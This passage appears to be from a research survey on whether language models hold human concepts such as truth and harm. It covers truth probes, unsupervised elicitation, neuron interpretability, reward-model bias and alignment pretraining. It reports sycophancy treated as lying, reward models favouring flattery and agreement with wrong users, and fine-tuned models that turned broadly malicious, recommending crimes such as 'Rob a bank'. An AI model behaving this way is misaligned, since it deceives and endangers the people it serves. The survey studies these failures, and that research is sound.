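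Even photographs collected separately reflect the same habits, such as people holding up a fish for the camera. Pictures from automatic cameras would help test for such cues, because nobody chooses the moment or poses the subject.

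## Searching language models for human concepts

Comparisons of models with each other and with people have mostly used everyday objects. Alignment depends more on concepts such as truth, honesty and harm, and researchers have looked for these directly in the representations of language models. Some train probes on human-labelled examples. Others search without labels, because people's labels may be wrong. Others try to identify what individual parts of the network represent.

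### Probes for truth

A truth probe learns from statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) record the model's representation at the final token, which can draw on the whole sentence, and train a linear probe on it to predict the label. Researchers call the probe's weights $w$ a truth direction.

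A truth direction that works on new sentences about cities may still reflect something peculiar to those sentences, so a stronger test is to apply the same weights to other kinds of statement. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

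Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements about cities, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." A direction that records whether a city and a country belong together, and ignores the word "not", would produce this result. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also handled negated statements, so the model does compute something closer to truth there. For arithmetic and counting, truth became readable in later layers, and probes transferred much less well to statements that took several steps to check. Asking the model to judge each statement changed the directions and sometimes improved transfer to factual statements.

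*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how far the wording alone can explain a probe's results. It trains a classifier on short sequences of words, without access to the model. On most collections of true and false statements, this classifier does little better than guessing, which counts in favour of the probes. The results are less favourable when the test statements differ in kind from the training statements. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the word classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. On the same test, earlier published probes had an accuracy of 7% with Llama-2-13B, barely better than the word classifier, and 55% with Llama-2-70B.

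Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic or within a work of fiction, along with descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others. The probes failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55.

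The first was sycophancy. The model answered a science question, then answered it again for a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This assumes the first answer was the model's real belief, although a model might reasonably give weight to an expert's opinion. The probes did better in models that had only been pretrained, scoring 0.74 in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions.

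In the second kind, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0 on these reversed labels, and one that tracked compliance with the user's expectation should score close to 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement, it did well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that training on a single kind fails to find the general ones. However, a direction can work for several kinds of statement without corresponding to a shared concept. Suppose that factual truth shifts the representation by +1 or −1 along a direction $a$, sycophancy does the same along an unrelated direction $b$, and neither affects the other's direction. A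 probe with weights $w=a+b$ then classifies both perfectly. It would fail on a third kind of lie encoded along $c$, and joint training on the first two cannot reveal this failure. Ying and colleagues also warn that a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

Ying and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour, and their results fit this possibility. They added truth directions to the activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. Narrow directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favoured the narrow directions. Still, truth could be read from the general direction even though adding it didn't help the model answer truthfully. The researchers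 suggest that the general direction may be a combination of the narrow directions that actually affect the model's answers.

Other studies also find that probes need varied training data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other collections. Training on several collections together helped a lot in newer models, adding 42 and 33 points on two collections for Mistral-7B, but very little in the GPT-2 family. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes transfer as challenging and cites evidence that paraphrases and typing errors can disrupt a probe.

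A truth probe could also be detecting what kind of author seems to be speaking. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a theory that models learn to group kinds of author by truthfulness because this helps predict what an author will write next. A model that does this would have learned the useful human category of reliability, but a probe for that category would miss a false statement written in the style of a careful expert.

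### Searching for truth without labels

Labelled examples become a problem when people cannot tell which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find truth by its logic instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" representations from each "Yes" text and does the same for "No", to remove the difference between the two words themselves. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", and training minimises

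$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second keeps the probe from simply outputting 0.5 every time. With $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. With both probabilities at 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25.

The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate. Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. The most encouraging result came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, which lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent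 search stayed above 82%.

Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to satisfy the two conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether a film review mentions a dog. Let the probe output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. The loss for each question is then

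$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

which is the lowest possible value. A second theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, has a counterpart that classifies the questions in any other way with the same loss, once a small bias in the original formula is corrected. Robinson and colleagues had found the same kind of tie in contrastive learning, between colour and shape. The theorems leave open whether a linear probe on a real model can express such a property, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method.

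One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search, a method meant for alignment, then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and neither did two standard ways of grouping data. The standard methods sorted the reviews by the added word, and contrast-consistent search often did too, depending on its random starting point. A map of the model's representations showed that the reviews still differed by sentiment, but less than by the added word. The model had encoded sentiment, but the search found whatever was most prominent, which is an example of easy-feature dominance.

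A more realistic cue had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might instead have used an even simpler shortcut, detecting whether "positive" or "negative" matched the word earlier in the prompt. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then predicted the wrong answer she would have given.

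Principal component analysis, a standard method that ignores logical consistency, agreed with contrast-consistent search more often than the accuracy of the two methods alone would predict. The logical conditions therefore seem to contribute little. Adding more conditions may not solve the problem either, because a model trained on internet text can predict it better by representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an attempt to remove prominent distractions before the search, but its analysis of the original method shows that once the most prominent feature is removed, the next one may not be knowledge.

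### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, get much better results by using the model's ability to learn from examples. Their method looks for a set of labels from which the pretrained model can predict each label, given all the others. For a collection $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

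Here $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with eight random labels. It adds or revises one label at a time, usually keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it. The model is then fine-tuned on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with claims such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Calling both claims false, and their opposites true, would be just as free of contradictions. But the word "harmless" already means something to the model, which makes the intended labels easier to predict. The table compares test accuracy, in per cent, with that of contrast-consistent search and of fine-tuning on supplied labels:

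| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues' method | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The supplied labels in the first two rows were correct answers. Those in the last row came from single annotators and are noisier than the majority votes used for testing. The method also guessed an author's gender from a blog post with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people.

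Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A scoring model built for Anthropic's production use rated it, on average, as highly as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. This is some of the best evidence that pretraining produces usable concepts of correctness and helpfulness. However, people still chose the questions, named the concept in the task description and set the rule about contradictions, so the method finds how the model interprets a phrase such as "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

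Wen and colleagues designed a test that they expected the method to fail. The task was to pick the better of two poems, where "better" meant containing the word "sun", but this rule was not disclosed. The method did no better than guessing. A language model can surely represent whether a poem contains "sun", but nothing in the task pointed to that concept. For the method to find a concept, it must therefore be both encoded and salient for the task, meaning that the model readily uses it to make sense of the examples.

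*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a code for describing behaviour, in which predictable behaviour has a short description, and argues that no better code is available in practice. On this account, the method favours labels that are simple for the model, and these are correct only if the intended concept is simpler for the model than competing concepts.

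Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when a rival to the intended concept is more salient. In place of Wen and colleagues' full procedure, they used a related method that takes less compute, in which the model labels examples, then relabels them with its earlier answers as a guide. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had compared simple methods of this kind with training on correct labels. Canavan and colleagues report that their method's labels are about as accurate as those of the full procedure. They also tested contrast-consistent search and probes trained on an easier task with known answers.

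Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. One of the two, picked at random, had an irrelevant feature. When that feature was a character's agreement with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. For a prompt asking which comments were sexually explicit, most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

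The methods also struggled to identify malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Only the probe trained on the easier task scored above 0.75, and it did so in a 70-billion-parameter model (0.87) but not in the 8-billion-parameter one (0.67). Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy tasks with unlabelled hard ones, helped only in some cases. Most of these tests used a small model, and truth might be more salient than politics in a stronger one. But nobody could check this on questions that people cannot answer, where developers would most want to use the methods, so a failure could go unnoticed.

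### From naming features to sharing concepts

Researchers can also start from the network's parts and ask what each one represents. Sparse autoencoders, which Colin and colleagues used on image models, rebuild a model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers then name each feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The method became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this view was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for it. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly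 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak responses are included and what counts as a single function.

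*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) supports the general point with a different measure, what each neuron contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

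Understanding individual neurons is not yet enough to understand a whole model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 7.8% of the active neurons in one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. A small average rise in loss can also include rare, large failures. If the loss is normally 2 bits per token, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058 bits, which could mean that one token in a hundred became more than fifty times less probable while the others stayed the same.

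Even a neuron with a single, clear function may not represent a human concept. One of Shone and Dunlap's example neurons makes the word "John" more likely in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. People have no category that contains those two things apart from their name. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so its label depends on whether one examines its inputs or its outputs. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the "do it yourself" examples might name the neuron after home repairs and miss that it began by detecting a spelling pattern.

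People naming a neuron from a set of passages also look for a familiar idea that connects them, and are less likely to notice a regularity in punctuation or sentence length. They can miss rare responses too. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second mode for "Tornado". If such a mode accounts for 1% of the passages that activate a neuron, a random sample of 20 passages will miss it 82% of the time. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a related objection to Goodfire's work, that explanations of neurons depend on the texts researchers examine, while much of the reason for studying networks is to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has thought to include.

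These problems matter most for a feature that someone has named "deception" or "harm". To check whether the name fits, researchers need to test the feature on cases where the concept appears without its usual signs, such as a calm and polite lie, or the signs appear without the concept, such as a violent scene in a history book. They also need to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the way they would expect from the name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) carried out part of this check in open models. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer behaviour. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, so they had clearly captured more than a list of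 words, but they did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because the neurons' categories only partly match what people call harmful, or just because the classifiers could combine many more features.

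## What fine-tuning builds on in a pretrained model

A neuron that detects harmful text shows that a model encodes something close to the concept of harm. Wentworth's last premise also requires that later training, given limited feedback, build on such a concept rather than on a cue that happens to fit the same feedback. Fine-tuning experiments can test this because researchers choose the feedback and can then see how the model behaves on questions the feedback didn't cover.

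### A narrow lesson that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The teaching material contained nearly the same flawed code as the original training data, so the models seem to have responded to what the code implied about the person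 writing it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank." Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the weakening of a model's refusals cannot be the only cause.

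Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still made the model broadly misaligned, even though a score carries much less information than a written example. The researchers conclude that misaligned behaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

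### A character the model already had

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, trained on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, to find what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

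Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers, introduced once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. Because the words were the same, the difference between the model's two representations reflects who is speaking. Throughout fine-tuning, he removed the directions that carried this difference, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. When he added the directions to the original model without fine-tuning it, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

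However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not separate that behaviour from the general character. The model had also already learned to follow instructions, which leaves open whether the directions came from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests that such directions often do, since directions for character traits taken from early pretraining checkpoints still steered the finished model.

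Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features linked to misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. A concept learned from villains in stories may therefore affect the assistant only when the training examples resemble the assistant's own answers. However, *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories alone can sometimes pass traits from human characters to an assistant that resembles them.

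A model could also have learned to give bad advice on one subject and behave well elsewhere. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, investigated why this is rare. According to the summary in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None improved behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss.

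The compression account of simplicity bias may explain why a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice also gives harmful advice on other subjects. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". If the training examples are all about medicine, the longer rule predicts them no better, so its extra length has no benefit.

These results support part of Wentworth's argument. From a few thousand examples, or as few as twenty, models learned a concept that people recognise and applied it to new subjects. If honesty were as easy to reach, a modest number of honest examples might also make a model honest on subjects the examples don't cover. But nobody had asked for a malicious assistant. The models learned a concept that fitted the examples and was easy to reach, and they could learn an unintended one in the same way when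 developers are trying to teach a good one.

### How far the character explains the behaviour

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that fine-tuning does not switch a model to an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they averaged the model's representations of the training prompts and measured how far each test prompt was from that average:

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\,\bar h_{\text{train}}\big)$$

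Here $h(x)$ is the representation of test prompt $x$ and $\bar h_{\text{train}}$ is the average representation of the training prompts. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, so distance probably predicts single answers less well. When they instead told a model to be evil, distance made no difference.

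The format of the training examples also mattered. Writing the same content as computer code instead of requests for advice lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. The direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers was similar after training on medical and on financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated after training on medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). Different datasets may therefore lead to different bad characters, or to something people wouldn't call a character. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 8 models and 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and likewise found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

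Harmless but odd examples can have a similar effect. *Position*, a 2026 paper subtitled "Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence", reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.0% in earlier work that used malicious code. A model might still associate bad taste with an unpleasant person, but the result makes it less certain that these models learn "malice". Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs also did not reproduce the original control result. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the same code with an educational purpose gave 4.5–8.0%.

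Surface cues can distort the measurements too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between fine-tuning on risky and safe financial advice, and at first found that 40 safe examples were enough to reverse the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Other reports of quick recovery need the same check, including Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

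Developers can also make the narrow solution easier to learn. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that training only a model's last three layers can teach the narrow behaviour without the unsafe behaviour spreading. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. A model asked for insecure code can produce it without being malicious, much as in the educational control. Anthropic cites evidence that this can prevent emergent misalignment and let a model learn only one of two traits that occur together. Both methods require developers to know which behaviour they don't want to spread.

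### Students that outperform their teachers

Feedback from people is usually right but contains mistakes. To study how a capable model learns from such feedback, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small model. They trained this weak teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger student on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

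$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has then recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the gap. A student that copied every answer of its teacher, mistakes included, would recover nothing.

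Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family and found that students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Wentworth's premise predicts this, since labels with many errors can still point to a concept that the student already has. But the results were worst on the task closest to learning human values from feedback, which was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task, which would be a score of 62% with the accuracies above.

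The language results improved when Burns and colleagues added a loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they disagree with the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example, that would raise the student's accuracy from 65% to 76%. The added loss helped mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

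Students still learned some of those mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the student finished its first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on this task, and about 15 more on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct labels. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues expect the student to copy its teacher perfectly, and Wentworth's window could close for the same reason.

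Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, including how people misjudge answers, so a human rater could be easier for them to imitate. The students' pretraining data also included text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text will exist for tasks beyond human ability.

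*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has since derived upper and lower bounds on the student's error. It concludes that the main limits come from the quality of the teacher and the training objective, and advises against training for too long on weak labels.

### What reward models learn from raters

Developers commonly train assistants with a reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices:

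$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A difference of 1 between two answers' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The assistant then learns to write answers that score highly. As with the contrastive loss, any property that helps predict people's choices can affect the score.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To test for agreement with the user, they took questions that each model had scored correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the wrong answer higher in 24–63% of cases. They had enough information to score the answers correctly, but agreement with the user often affected their scores more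 than correctness did.

Developers who correct for a known cue, such as length, can introduce the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with short and long correct ones. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove this bias, favoured short answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

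A reward model could pick up such preferences from its raters or exaggerate them itself. To distinguish the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and asked people and models which answer was better. Across five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

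Wentworth's concern was that a model would learn how raters behave instead of what they value. The results for flattering answers fit this concern, since the reward models' preferences were close to people's own. But the models also favoured jargon and vagueness, which the people in the test did not. This suggests that a model can instead learn a crude approximation of how raters behave.

The training data helps to explain this. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. Recording each of these choices takes 1 bit without any information about the answers, but an average of 0.93 bits if the model uses the presence of a list, a saving of 0.07 bits. If a rule for detecting lists took 100 bits to describe, it would therefore save more bits than it used after about 1,400 such comparisons. The saving would be smaller for a model that could already estimate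 the quality of the answers, because some answers with lists are better. But reward models often train on far more comparisons than this, so learning even a weak tendency among raters can reduce the total number of bits.

Describing the intended values in words does not necessarily prevent the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma chose between answers while following Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that scores answers on a list of named behaviours, and it gave sycophancy a positive weight. Requiring undesirable behaviours to have zero or negative weights made the reward model less sensitive to users' opinions, but this works only for behaviours that somebody has thought to list.

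Removing one cue can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models represent answers that exploit length and answers that exploit sycophancy in almost the same way, and that training an assistant to exploit one also makes it exploit the other more. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length, hedging and answer position, with little loss of accuracy, by removing a direction for each bias from the reward model's representation. They could not use this method to make the models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing other problems.

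These studies measure the reward model, and an assistant trained on it may not pick up all its biases. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can strengthen a bias. For a significant share of questions that contained a misconception, reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the misconception than to answers that corrected it. Training the assistant to increase its score on these questions therefore teaches it to repeat the error.

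### Changing what the model reads first

If fine-tuning builds on concepts from pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change its results. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text. In one version they removed most discussion of AI. In two others they added artificial documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often, in per cent, they chose the misaligned one before any further training:

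| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs may have had no preference. The effect of the documents about well-behaved AIs is much clearer, and it extended to scenarios that the documents did not cover. It also persisted after both that model and the one trained on ordinary text received identical fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

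The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one after this fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) similarly found that models trained only on the safest text were easier to trick into harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning than models trained on all the text. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text helped, as did adding examples of refusals and moral education. A model may need a concept of harm before training can teach it to avoid harm.

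In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments expressed the intended character's views, based on a written set of values. Some models, with up to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, while others were trained on the same comments only in its last stage. All then received the same fine-tuning.

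Only the models trained on the comments from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Their advantage over models given the comments late was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on less data and 19 for the larger one. Adding the comments late worked at least as well for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning examples did not match the character from pretraining, so later training still had to connect the assistant to that character.

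Tice and colleagues found less reason to start early. After fine-tuning, their models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when trained on a tenth as many at the end. The documents described scenarios like those in the main test, and how to act in such scenarios may be easier to learn late than values that apply to unfamiliar dilemmas. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that the best time to introduce safety data depends on the goal. In ordinary use, models resisted attacks best when the data first appeared partway through pretraining, but a method for steering their output worked better when the data was included from the start.

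These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and most of the tests were multiple choice. A model could do well on them by learning which option sounds responsible, a cue much like a confident tone. Tice and colleagues also found that training a model on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect it against emergent misalignment.
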